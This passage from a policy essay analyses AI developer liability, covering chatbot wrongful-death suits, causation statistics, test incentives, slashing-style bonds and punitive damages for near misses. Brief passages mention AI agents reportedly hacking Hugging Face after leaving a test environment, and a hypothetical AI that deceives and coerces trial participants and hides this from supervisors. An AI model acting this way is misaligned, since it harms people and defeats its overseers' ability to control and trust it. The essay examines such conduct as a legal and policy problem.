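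| Any reasonable observer | Reporting an absurd price; withholding data; ignoring valid transactions | Making false statements about a person; exceeding a published limit on a test |
| Only the victim | Colluding to reveal a secret early | Leaking a confidential conversation |

The absurd price comes from an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with prices from outside markets. If an oracle reports that a bitcoin is worth one dollar, anyone can recognize the mistake, but the blockchain's software cannot check it. Anyone can look up an old bitcoin price, but only people watching the network at the time can confirm other faults, such as validators ignoring a transaction.

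Suppose the owner of a secret splits it among several computers. If the computers' operators combine the pieces early, the owner knows that the secret has leaked, but outsiders can't tell whether the operators leaked it or the owner is lying. According to Eigen Labs, penalties can't deter such a leak, so the owner can only make collusion harder by using many independent operators.

When software can't establish a fault, people have to decide, and they may punish the innocent. Some systems penalize anyone whose report differs from the majority's, so if seven of ten oracles conspire to report a false price, the three honest ones lose their stakes. Other systems leave the decision to a committee, which could be just as corrupt. On Ethereum, users and exchanges provide a further safeguard. If a majority approves invalid blocks, they can refuse to follow the majority's version of the chain, and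 the coins on that version then lose their value.

A court is also a committee. A developer relies on appeals, rules of evidence and independent judges for protection against a bad judgment, because the developer can't escape the judgment by persuading the public to ignore it. An industry body in which developers voted on one another's penalties would protect them much less, since each member could gain from a rival's loss.

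Most serious AI harm doesn't clearly fit any of the three classes. People who read a chat log will usually agree on what the chatbot wrote, but they may disagree about whether it caused a death. The whitepaper's classes concern only whether someone broke a rule, while a claim for damages must also connect the breach to the loss. Even the model's behaviour can become impossible to check, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, and there may be no log or copy of the earlier version.

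### A chatbot and a suicide

A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would not have happened if nothing had been wrong with the defendant's conduct or product, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that each point is more likely true than not.

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

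His history is relevant to causation because it suggests that he might have died anyway. The referrals suggest that some of OpenAI's safeguards worked. A court could accept both points and still find for the family if the chatbot also encouraged him and he would not have died without that encouragement. The suit also alleges that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. If that is true, OpenAI could have taken a further precaution.

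The user's role in causing the harm is especially hard to assess here because the user is also the victim. Defendants often argue that a suicide is the person's own decision and so breaks the chain of causation. This argument is weaker if the person was a child or if the product distorted their judgment.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT distorted his judgment. In its complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, the estate blames ChatGPT for a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" and argues that the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with the chatbot. His readiness to believe could help the defence, since he might have found support for his delusions elsewhere.

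The two deaths have also led to separate lawsuits, a state case over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and a federal case over whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The courts could find that the same conversations were a legal cause of one death but not the other.

### A cyberattack carried out with a model

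When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to show that the attack would have failed without the model. Suppose that 40% of such attacks succeed without it and 60% succeed with it. Out of 100 attacks that use the model, 60 succeed, and 40 of those would have succeeded anyway. For any one successful attack, the chance that the model made the difference is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.40}{0.60} = \frac{1}{3}$$

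Neither the hospital nor any other victim can show from these statistics alone that the model was more likely than not the cause, so the developer pays nothing, although its model caused a third of the successful attacks. If the model raised the success rate to more than 80%, every victim could meet the standard, and the developer might have to pay for all the attacks, including those that would have succeeded anyway. Detailed logs could help establish what the model contributed to a particular attack. Courts could also award each victim a third of the loss, so that the developer would pay for about as much harm as it caused.

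The attacker's part in the harm is obvious because the attacker intended it, but the developer can argue that it isn't responsible for a stranger's crime. OpenAI has made that argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

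That defence would be less convincing if the developer had tested the model's hacking ability before release. It wouldn't have known about the particular attacker, but it would have known that the model could do what the attacker wanted. A developer can't use the defence when its own agents carry out the attack without a criminal user, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face.

### Harm from modified open weights

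If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. The developer then has no log of what the model did. Investigators would have to find the modified model, work out which published model it came from, and show that the attacker couldn't have caused the same harm with a different one. The last step becomes harder as more capable open models appear.

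Responsibility may also lie with several people. One person may remove a model's safeguards, another may distribute the modified model, and a third may use it to commit a crime. The original developer can then argue that the dangerous product was no longer its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would limit that defence. To escape responsibility as the manufacturer, a developer would have to prove that someone else had changed the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count as such a change, nor would any modification that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable. Developers already know that people can retrain open models to remove safeguards, so the defence would rarely succeed when that was how the harm came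 about.

The bill would therefore shift much of the dispute from the user's role to what the developer could foresee. The victim would still have to trace the harm to the model.

### How actual claims have fared

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general.

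The most informative ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother's suit against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She did not decide whether the allegations were true, and no court will, because the case settled.

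The table shows where the main private claims stood in late October 2026, including defamation claims, which allege that a chatbot's false statements damaged someone's reputation.

| Claim | What a court decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Most claims could proceed | Settled on undisclosed terms |
| Similar suits by other families against Character.AI | No finding of liability | Settled on undisclosed terms |
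| Raine v. OpenAI | No finding of liability | Pending |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | The federal suit could continue alongside the state case | Pending |
| Robby Starbuck v. Meta, over a false claim that he joined the January 6 Capitol riot | No finding of liability | Settled; Starbuck became a consultant to Meta |
| Marcelo Tavares v. Google in Brazil, over a false claim that he owned a betting site | Google was liable | R$20,000, or about $4,000 |

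The Brazilian award is tiny, but the case shows why defamation is easier to trace to a model. The chatbot's words do the damage directly, and a court can check whether they are false. After a suicide or a shooting, the court has to decide how the chatbot's words affected someone's actions.

The suits against Character.AI took up to two years and ended without a verdict. Associated Press (2026) reported in January that the company and Google had agreed to settle the Florida suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents didn't disclose the terms. The companies may have paid a great deal, but other developers can't learn from a secret settlement how much they stand to lose, and deterrence depends on how much they expect to lose.

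Character Technologies' bankruptcy isn't clear evidence that liability can ruin a developer. The company filed on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But the company also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

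In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits, including the Raine case, alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets the plaintiffs share evidence from OpenAI, so a document that one family obtains could help the others.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. This may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because consumer protection laws generally let a state penalize a deceptive statement without proving that it caused a particular person's death. The states would still need evidence that the statements were misleading, and much of that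 evidence concerns what OpenAI knew.

### What could show that a developer knew

A test result is usually the best evidence of what the developer knew, because it has a date and a score and refers to a particular version of the model. If the developer has also published a limit, that shows which scores it considered unacceptable. For example, when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, outsiders could see the conflict without access to confidential emails.

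Internal warnings are harder to interpret. Suppose safety staff raise 200 concerns in a year and four turn out to be right. After a disaster, a court will hear about the warning that came true but may not hear about the 196 that didn't. A warning is more persuasive if it was specific and reached the people who made the decision.

The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rely on warnings of this kind. OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Citing whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, the province alleges that members of the team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According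 to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), other suits allege that the company's global affairs team rejected the recommendations, and OpenAI denies the claims.

Even if these allegations are true, they mostly concern what OpenAI knew about one user. To show that a developer released a model it knew was unsafe, a regulator would need evidence about the model itself. The eight states come closer to this in their suits. They cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of dangers in its products and that it moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

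Whistleblowers are valuable partly because outsiders don't know which documents to request. An employee who can name the test and the meeting where managers discussed it may save investigators months. But one employee may have seen only part of the evidence, so investigators still need the documents.

People in the same company may also know different things. An engineer may have seen a failed test while the executive who approved the release saw only a favourable summary. The definition of a known-unsafe model avoids this problem because it depends on what evidence the developer had, not on what its managers believed.

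Negligence and strict liability use such evidence differently. Under negligence, a court asks whether a reasonable developer would have released the model, given what this developer knew or should have known. A failed test makes the release much harder to defend, and "should have known" can also cover a developer that avoided finding out. Strict liability doesn't require knowledge, although knowledge may matter to a claim that the developer failed to warn its customers.

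Punitive damages usually require proof of much more than negligence. In California, the plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". A company has to pay them only if a director, officer or other senior person was personally at fault or approved the conduct. A failed test that nobody reported to management might therefore be enough to prove negligence but not to win punitive damages.

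### When a developer is better off not testing

A penalty for known hazards gives a developer a reason not to look for them, because the developer can avoid the penalty either by repairing the model or by never learning that it needs repair.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious hazard. A thorough test costs $20 million and always finds the hazard, and a complete repair costs $1 billion, mostly in postponed sales. A developer expects to pay $1.5 billion in penalties, but only if it knowingly releases a hazardous model, so it will repair any hazard it finds. Testing therefore costs it $20 million plus a 20% chance of a $1 billion repair, or $220 million on average. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing. Raising the penalty wouldn't encourage testing, because a developer that tested would already repair any hazard it found.

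The table shows how other rules could change the decision. The damages and penalties are expected amounts, so they already account for the chance that the developer never pays them.

| Rule | Average cost without testing | Average cost with testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for known hazards only | $0 | $220 million | No |
| The same, plus a $300 million fine for not testing, with a 90% chance of being caught | $270 million | $220 million | Yes |
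| Strict liability, with damages of $1.5 billion if the model is hazardous | $300 million | $220 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, with damages of $500 million if the model is hazardous | $100 million | $120 million | No |
| Courts always presume that an untested hazard was known | $300 million | $220 million | Yes |
| Courts presume this half the time | $150 million | $220 million | No |

A duty to test is relatively easy to enforce, because a regulator can ask for the results. But it does little to ensure that the test is thorough. A superficial test that costs $1 million and finds only a tenth of hazards would satisfy a badly written rule, and the developer would spend $21 million on average, including repairs. Under strict liability with damages of $1.5 billion, the superficial test would cost the developer an average of $291 million, because most hazards would remain in the model,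 so the developer would choose the thorough test.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to test its model only if the damages are large enough to make it act on the result. With damages of $500 million, the developer would release the model even if the test found a hazard, so it has no reason to pay for the test. The damages a developer expects to pay are likely to be too small when victims have trouble proving causation or the developer can't pay the full amount.

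A presumption against developers that can't show their tests has to be at least as damaging as the worst possible record. Otherwise, a developer with proof of its own guilt would be better off losing it. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results and other safety records for at least six years. If records were missing, a court could draw conclusions against the developer, but it wouldn't have to.

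Developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and large customers may ask for safety results. A penalty for known hazards is therefore more likely to distort testing than to end it. A developer might skip the tests most likely to reveal hazards, describe results vaguely or discourage staff from writing down their concerns.

A developer is more likely to report a hazard it discovers after release if prompt disclosure protects it from penalties. Suppose that reporting a hazard brings a certain penalty of $400 million, while hiding it carries a 30% chance of being caught and penalized $1 billion. Hiding the hazard costs only $300 million on average, so the developer stays silent. If prompt reporting cancelled the $400 million penalty, the developer would report the hazard whenever repairing or withdrawing the model cost less than $300 million.

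The protection shouldn't cover hazards that the developer knew about at release. Otherwise, a developer could release a dangerous model and report the danger the next day. The protection also shouldn't cancel compensation for victims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar balance for outside researchers and auditors, with legal protection for good-faith work provided that auditors follow established best practices and no gap in liability results.

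### Strengths and faults of a conduct trigger

A conduct trigger removes causation from the dispute. The regulator only has to show which version the developer released and that this version exceeded the limit. It doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, or that a criminal couldn't have used another model.

Part of the evidence could resemble the proof of double-signing. Suppose an independent auditor tests a model and signs a statement that it exceeds the limit. The statement includes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Before releasing any model, the developer must sign a statement containing the model's fingerprint. If the same fingerprint appears in both statements, the two signatures prove that the developer released a version the auditor rejected. Inspectors would still need access to the developer's servers to check that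 the developer is running the version it signed for.

But the signatures wouldn't prove that the auditor was right. An incompetent auditor could cost an innocent developer its stake, much as a corrupt committee could cost an honest validator its deposit. The developer would need a chance to challenge the result before losing any money. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in an audit without gaining influence over its conclusions.

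Chance can also produce the wrong result. Suppose a model may comply with at most 5% of dangerous requests, and the auditor tests it on 400 requests chosen at random. A model with a true rate of 6% has about a 24% chance of passing. If the developer can take the test five times with new requests and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 74%. A model with a true rate of 4% has about a 13% chance of failing a single test. With 4,000 requests and only one attempt, each model has less than a 1% chance of getting the wrong result.

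A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer in general. Auditors can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, and would standardize the terms of engagement so that developers couldn't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because even a small change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

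Current audits can't reliably expose a developer that is determined to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that current practice had reached only the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible. A conduct trigger could therefore work fairly well against a developer that records a bad result and releases the model anyway, but less well against one that hides or falsifies its results.

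The limit may be a poor measure of danger, as xAI's limit on lying may have been, and it doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to measure. A rule about hacking ability, for example, wouldn't apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, so victims of other hazards would still need to claim damages and prove causation.

If developers set their own limits, the penalty falls hardest on those that set strict ones. A developer that promises to stay below 5% forfeits its stake at 6%, while a rival that promises to stay below 20% can release a model three times as dangerous without penalty. Both would have good reason to set the loosest limit they can. A common limit would remove that incentive, but a regulator would have to set it for models it may understand less well than their developers do.

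## Collecting the stake

Proof of a breach deters a developer only if someone can then take its money. In the worked example, collecting after harm had an 80% chance of success and took five years, while collecting after a breach had a 90% chance and took one year. Collection can also fail on a blockchain, even though its software already holds the deposits, because validators can withdraw them and an attacker may control many of the votes on whether to confiscate them.

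### Punishing only the attacker

Bitcoin holds no deposits, so any punishment for an attack falls on everyone. Token toxicity is one such punishment. Users could also change the calculation that mining machines perform, which would make the specialized machines of the attacker and every honest miner useless. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* calls such penalties "scorched earth" and contrasts them with targeted punishment, which takes money from the attacker and leaves honest participants unharmed.

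Targeted punishment has three requirements. The attack must leave a certificate of guilt, evidence that by itself proves to any observer which validators broke the rules. Honest participants must receive this certificate before the attacker can cash out. They must then agree on a new version of the record in which the guilty validators have lost their stakes, even though the attacker still has votes and will try to stop them.

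The paper proves three theorems about when a blockchain can meet these requirements after an attack that makes two conflicting histories final.

| Conditions on the network | Attacker's share | Is targeted punishment possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may be offline | At least half | No |
| Honest validators are always online, but messages may take an unknown time | At least a third | No |
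| Honest validators are always online, and messages arrive within a known time | Less than two-thirds | Yes |

When honest participants can be offline, a dishonest group can pretend that they were. Suppose an honest group and a dishonest group have equal resources. The dishonest group sends the honest group nothing, secretly builds its own history, and publishes it later. A newcomer then sees two groups that each claim to have heard nothing from the other, and can't tell which is lying. Any rule that punished the dishonest group would punish the honest one if their roles were reversed.

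When messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the evidence can arrive too late. Suppose three groups are equal in size and only the middle one is dishonest. While messages between the outer groups are delayed, the middle group tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. Each outer group eventually confirms payments with the middle group's votes, and the two histories conflict. By the time the outer groups can communicate and discover the conflict, the middle group may have withdrawn its deposits and sold them. If it has, even scorched-earth punishment fails, because the attacker no longer owns anything that could lose value.

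If delays have a known limit, the blockchain can solve this problem by holding deposits for longer than that limit. In an emergency the limit might be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact one another outside the network. This is why Ethereum makes departing validators wait. The paper's protocol also adds a third round of voting, because with the usual two, honest participants might not receive the certificate of guilt in time.

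*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) gives a rough intuition for the two-thirds limit. In the earlier example of 300 validators, an attacker who controls 199 needs at least 100 of them to double-sign, and the evidence against those validators excludes them from the vote on punishment. The attacker has at most 99 of the other 200, so the 101 honest validators can outvote it. An attacker who started with 200 of the 300 would have 100 of the remaining 200 and could block the confiscation. Budish, who proved the theorems with two coauthors, compares an attacker of this size to someone who controls the legal system.

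The theorems apply to voting protocols, not companies or courts, but they are a useful analogy. A developer's penalty also depends on whether proof arrives before the money is gone and whether the people with the power to seize it agree to do so.

### Money that leaves before the judgment

A validator has to wait before it can withdraw its stake, but a company can pay its shareholders at any time before a judgment, as long as it can still pay its debts. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash when it releases an unsafe model and then pays shareholders $3 billion a year. If a court orders it to pay $20 billion in damages after five years, only $5 billion of that cash remains. Creditors can ask a court to undo payments that a company made to evade them or while it was insolvent, but courts usually won't undo dividends that a healthy company paid before anyone knew about the harm.

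Shareholders who sell in time escape the loss too, much as the middle group of validators does by selling its coins.

Stalling is hard to punish in both systems. A validator that stops voting may be attacking the network or have lost its internet connection, so Ethereum penalizes missed votes lightly at first. Budish calculates that an attacker could halt Ethereum for a day at a cost of 0.09% of the honest stake, for a week at 4.68% and for two weeks at 20.53%. A court can also make delay more expensive over time by adding interest to damages. Interest at 10% a year would offset a five-year delay as fully as a deposit earning the same rate.

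According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the vast majority of tort cases, which are claims for civil wrongs such as negligence, end in dismissal or settlement rather than a judgment. A settlement collects money sooner than a trial would, but the prospect of a long wait weakens the victims' bargaining position. If victims have a 50% chance of winning $10 billion in five years, the developer would pay up to about $3.1 billion today to settle, leaving aside legal costs, but victims with urgent medical bills might accept $2 billion.

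Bankruptcy halts most other lawsuits against a company while one court decides who gets what. The owners lose the company's future profits as well as its current assets, so they have a reason to avoid it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this incentive can either help or harm safety. A firm whose main bankruptcy risk is liability may take even more care than a firm that could pay any damages. A firm more likely to fail because of poor sales takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. An AI developer facing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills could be in the second position if its sales disappointed.

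A judgment may also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer without substantial assets in the country where the harm occurred (Weil 2024, *The limits of liability*). Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. A country could instead demand a deposit before a developer served local customers, but a company that published its model's weights abroad and didn't want those customers could avoid the deposit.

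### When the government depends on the developer

A developer that the government depends on may be nearly as hard to punish as an attacker with two-thirds of the stake, even though the developer has no vote on its own punishment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that governments can't credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry, and links this problem to the 2008 financial crisis.

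Raising the penalty can then lower the expected penalty. Suppose a government would enforce a $5 billion penalty with 90% probability, but a $50 billion penalty with only 5% probability because the larger one would close the company. The expected penalty falls from $4.5 billion to $2.5 billion. A stake the company can survive losing is more likely to be collected, which is another advantage of the conduct trigger. Its $4.1 billion stake is about 0.4% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic before its listing.

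A locked deposit makes the threat even more believable because the developer has already been operating without that money, so it wouldn't have to close a data centre or lay anyone off to pay. Officials could still decide to return the deposit. The law could make this harder by requiring automatic forfeiture after a finding of breach, so that only a public vote of the legislature could spare the developer.

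If the government owns the developer, even a locked deposit achieves little, because the state would be paying itself. Weil points out that governments are often immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political incentives than economic ones.

### What it costs to lock up the stake

Budish's main argument is that security based only on money at risk is expensive, because its cost rises in proportion to what an attacker could gain. A blockchain has to pay the people who secure it. Let $N$ be the amount of computing power or stake they provide, $c$ the cost of providing one unit for as long as an attack lasts, and $p$ the total the blockchain pays them over that time. New participants join until there is no profit left, so $Nc = p$. An attacker has to match their resources, which costs about $Nc$, so the blockchain is safe only if $Nc$ exceeds the attacker's gain, $V$. Putting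 the two together gives

$$p > V$$

Over any period as long as an attack would take, the blockchain must pay out more than the attacker could gain. Protecting against a $1 billion attack therefore costs a thousand times as much as protecting against a $1 million one. In Budish's main estimate for Bitcoin, protection against a $40 billion attack would cost as much each year as the world produces.

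Slashing makes security much cheaper, because the attacker loses the stake itself and not just the cost of holding it for a short time. If $r$ is the interest rate, the condition becomes $p > rV$. At 5% a year, the yearly payments have to exceed only 5% of the possible gain, though the cost still doubles whenever the gain does.

A legal system spreads its cost more widely. Budish compares two banks. One relies only on its own guards and needs enough of them to beat any gang of robbers, while the other can also call the police. The same police can protect every bank in a city unless robbers attack them all at once. The prospect of prison also deters people the courts never have to try. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, which protect far more than banks.

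A locked stake costs a developer the return it gives up on the money. Budish puts this cost below 1% a year for ordinary collateral, because it still earns a market return. That estimate may be too low for a fast-growing developer that is short of cash. If its deposit earned 4% while its capital cost 10%, locking up the money would cost 6% of the stake a year.

The table applies both rates to the worked example. It assumes that the developer would also forfeit the deposit's earnings and that collection is certain because someone else already holds the money. The stakes are therefore smaller than the $4.1 billion and $80.5 billion needed when a regulator or court has to collect afterwards.

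| Trigger | Cost of locking up money | Required deposit | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 1% | $3.4 billion | $34 million |
| Conduct | 6% | $3.5 billion | $210 million |
| Harm | 1% | $42 billion | $420 million |
| Harm | 6% | $53 billion | $3.2 billion |

A deposit that depends on harm must also stay locked until any harm has appeared and a court has ruled on it. Even at the 1% rate, locking it up for five years would cost about $2.1 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion gain it is meant to outweigh, and careful developers would pay this too. A deposit that depends on conduct could go back to the developer after about a year if the regulator had found no breach. For the largest estimated gain, $47 billion, the conduct deposit would be about $79 billion, costing $790 million a year at the 1% rate.

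Better enforcement can replace some of the collateral. If the regulator raised its chance of proving a breach from 60% to 90%, the conduct deposit would fall by a third. At the 6% rate, that would save five developers a total of about $350 million a year, enough to pay for many inspectors.

### Who holds the bond and who can take it

On a blockchain, the same software holds the deposit and confiscates it. For an AI developer's deposit, separate institutions should probably do these jobs, because a regulator that could add forfeited deposits to its own budget would have a financial incentive to find breaches. A bank could hold the money, a court or independent panel could rule on the breach, and the proceeds could go to victims or the treasury.

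In *Resourced Authority*, published in August, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) present a model that separates some of these jobs. The deployer, the company that runs an AI agent, puts a bond in escrow before the agent starts. Afterwards, records from the chips show which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether anyone came to harm. An auditor or court-like body decides that, and its finding can be challenged and appealed to a slower, more trusted process. If the finding of harm survives, the deployer loses the bond.

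The bond goes to people the agent harmed, although Chandra and colleagues describe it as "burned". To qualify, those people must have put up money beforehand to oppose the agent, so a victim who hadn't seen the danger coming gets nothing.

In return, a deployer that stays within the authorized limits can lose no more than the bond. It will therefore run the agent whenever its benefit exceeds the bond multiplied by the chance of a finding of harm. If that chance is 5%, the bond must be more than 20 times the benefit to deter the deployer. The model excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm. In those cases, a fixed safety limit applies, and no amount of support can raise it.

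A developer might also post a bond voluntarily to win the trust of customers or a regulator, but a court might refuse to enforce it. According to NCLC's *Restoring the Wisdom of the Common Law*, the common law has for at least three centuries prohibited contract terms that impose a penalty greater than the damage from the breach. The parties can agree on damages in advance if the loss is hard to determine. But under the modern American rule, which the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted, the sum must be "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss".

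This rule kept the city of Rye, New York, from collecting a bond in the 1970s. The city had refused to let people occupy six finished apartment buildings until the builders posted a $100,000 bond for the timely completion of six more. The builders agreed to pay $200 for each day of delay and, as Casebriefs recounts, finished more than 500 days late. When the city claimed the whole bond, the court treated it as an unenforceable penalty, because no statute authorized it and the city had no evidence that the sum was reasonably related to any loss. According to LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance*, the court also worried that cities could abuse their control over permits, because builders often can't bargain with them as equals.

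The rule poses the greatest problem for the conduct trigger. If a developer breaches its promise by releasing a model that hurts nobody, there may be no loss to justify a forfeiture of $3.4 billion. A bond that pays for actual damage is legally safer, but it would have to be about twelve times as large to deter the same release.

English courts are more flexible. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, they have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in enforcing the promise, and that interest need not be financial. Preventing a catastrophe seems to qualify. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, applies the test to pledges that humans can take over from an AI, and knows of no court that has yet recognized an interest of that kind. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also expects parties to avoid the rule by replacing penalties with ordinary obligations.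 For example, a developer might pay a fee at release and earn most of it back by passing later audits.

A legislature could remove the doubt by writing the forfeiture into a statute, although constitutional limits on excessive fines might still apply.

### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

AI could cause harm too large for anyone to pay for, or harm that leaves no court to order payment, a problem with no equivalent in ordinary slashing. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company would take the bet because it would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

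Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make the company pay for the risk while it still can. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates the method with an AI that runs a trial of a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and the court awards them that $10 million as ordinary compensation. The jury then estimates how much worse things could have gone. Suppose it finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is

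$$0.002 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$2 \text{ billion}$$

Dividing this among the hundred participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out Weil's general formula. In slightly different notation, each plaintiff's punitive award is

$$A = R \times \frac{h}{H} \times \frac{e}{\bar{e}}$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company deployed the system. $h$ is the plaintiff's harm, and $H$ is all the compensable harm the company could expect to cause. The last fraction compares injuries by how closely they are connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, $e$ is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, $e$ is 0.2.

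Suppose that half the harm in the drug trial came from the AI's deception, with $e$ equal to 1, and half from ordinary dosing errors, with $e$ equal to 0.2. The average $e$ is 0.6, so the people the AI deceived would share about $1.67 billion and the victims of dosing errors about $330 million. The company would then have much more reason to prevent deception.

Because $H$ is the harm the company could *expect*, the award should be larger when near misses are rare. Weil's example works only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to rise to $20 billion. If near misses are rare enough, the company can't pay that award either. A developer with the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in ready funds and credit would face the full cost of this risk only if the chance of a near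 miss was at least about 1.4%.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no near miss to sue over. Weil replied that the method works even if no near miss occurs, as long as companies think one is likely. A company also can't be sure that its system would give no warning, since a slightly different version would. But Weil concedes that some dangers may produce no near misses and would need other policies.

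A company might also concentrate on preventing the small harms that lead to lawsuits. The formula discourages this up to a point. If the company in the drug example halved the expected injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk, it would pay less compensation but still owe $2 billion in punitive damages. But if it eliminated small harms, nobody could sue and it would pay nothing for the catastrophic risk. Weil told AXRP that this is a real worry.

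Near misses cause a similar problem. *Visible to the Court* (2026), which examines AI cases in US federal court opinions, notes that negligence law typically requires actual harm, so near misses that injure nobody are unlikely to be litigated. Hugging Face was a victim when OpenAI's agents hacked it. If engineers had stopped the agents as they left the test environment, the agents would have been just as dangerous, but there would have been no victim.

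Courts may also estimate the risk badly. Filan pictured a jury choosing between an expert who says the failure had little to do with any catastrophe and one who says the opposite, and Weil agreed that trials would probably go this way. Weil argued that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Random errors would do less damage than a consistent bias, because a company that is equally likely to face an award of $1 billion or $3 billion still expects to pay $2 billion. A consistent bias might arise if, for example, most juries regarded an AI catastrophe as science fiction and set $R$ close to zero.

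The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, under which punitive damages would rise with the number of dangerous features on a checklist. Weil finds that formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one in legislation if juries could easily estimate its inputs.

Legislation would probably be necessary anyway. The punitive damages in the drug example are 200 times the compensation, and courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples. Courts also require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules on their own, and notes that they haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice on punitive damages.

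### Charges, licences and bans

A government could instead charge the developer at release, before a catastrophe that could leave no one to pay or collect. Under one such idea, "apocalypse insurance", the developer would immediately compensate everyone whose life it put at risk. Ordinary insurance wouldn't work, because an insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay a claim.

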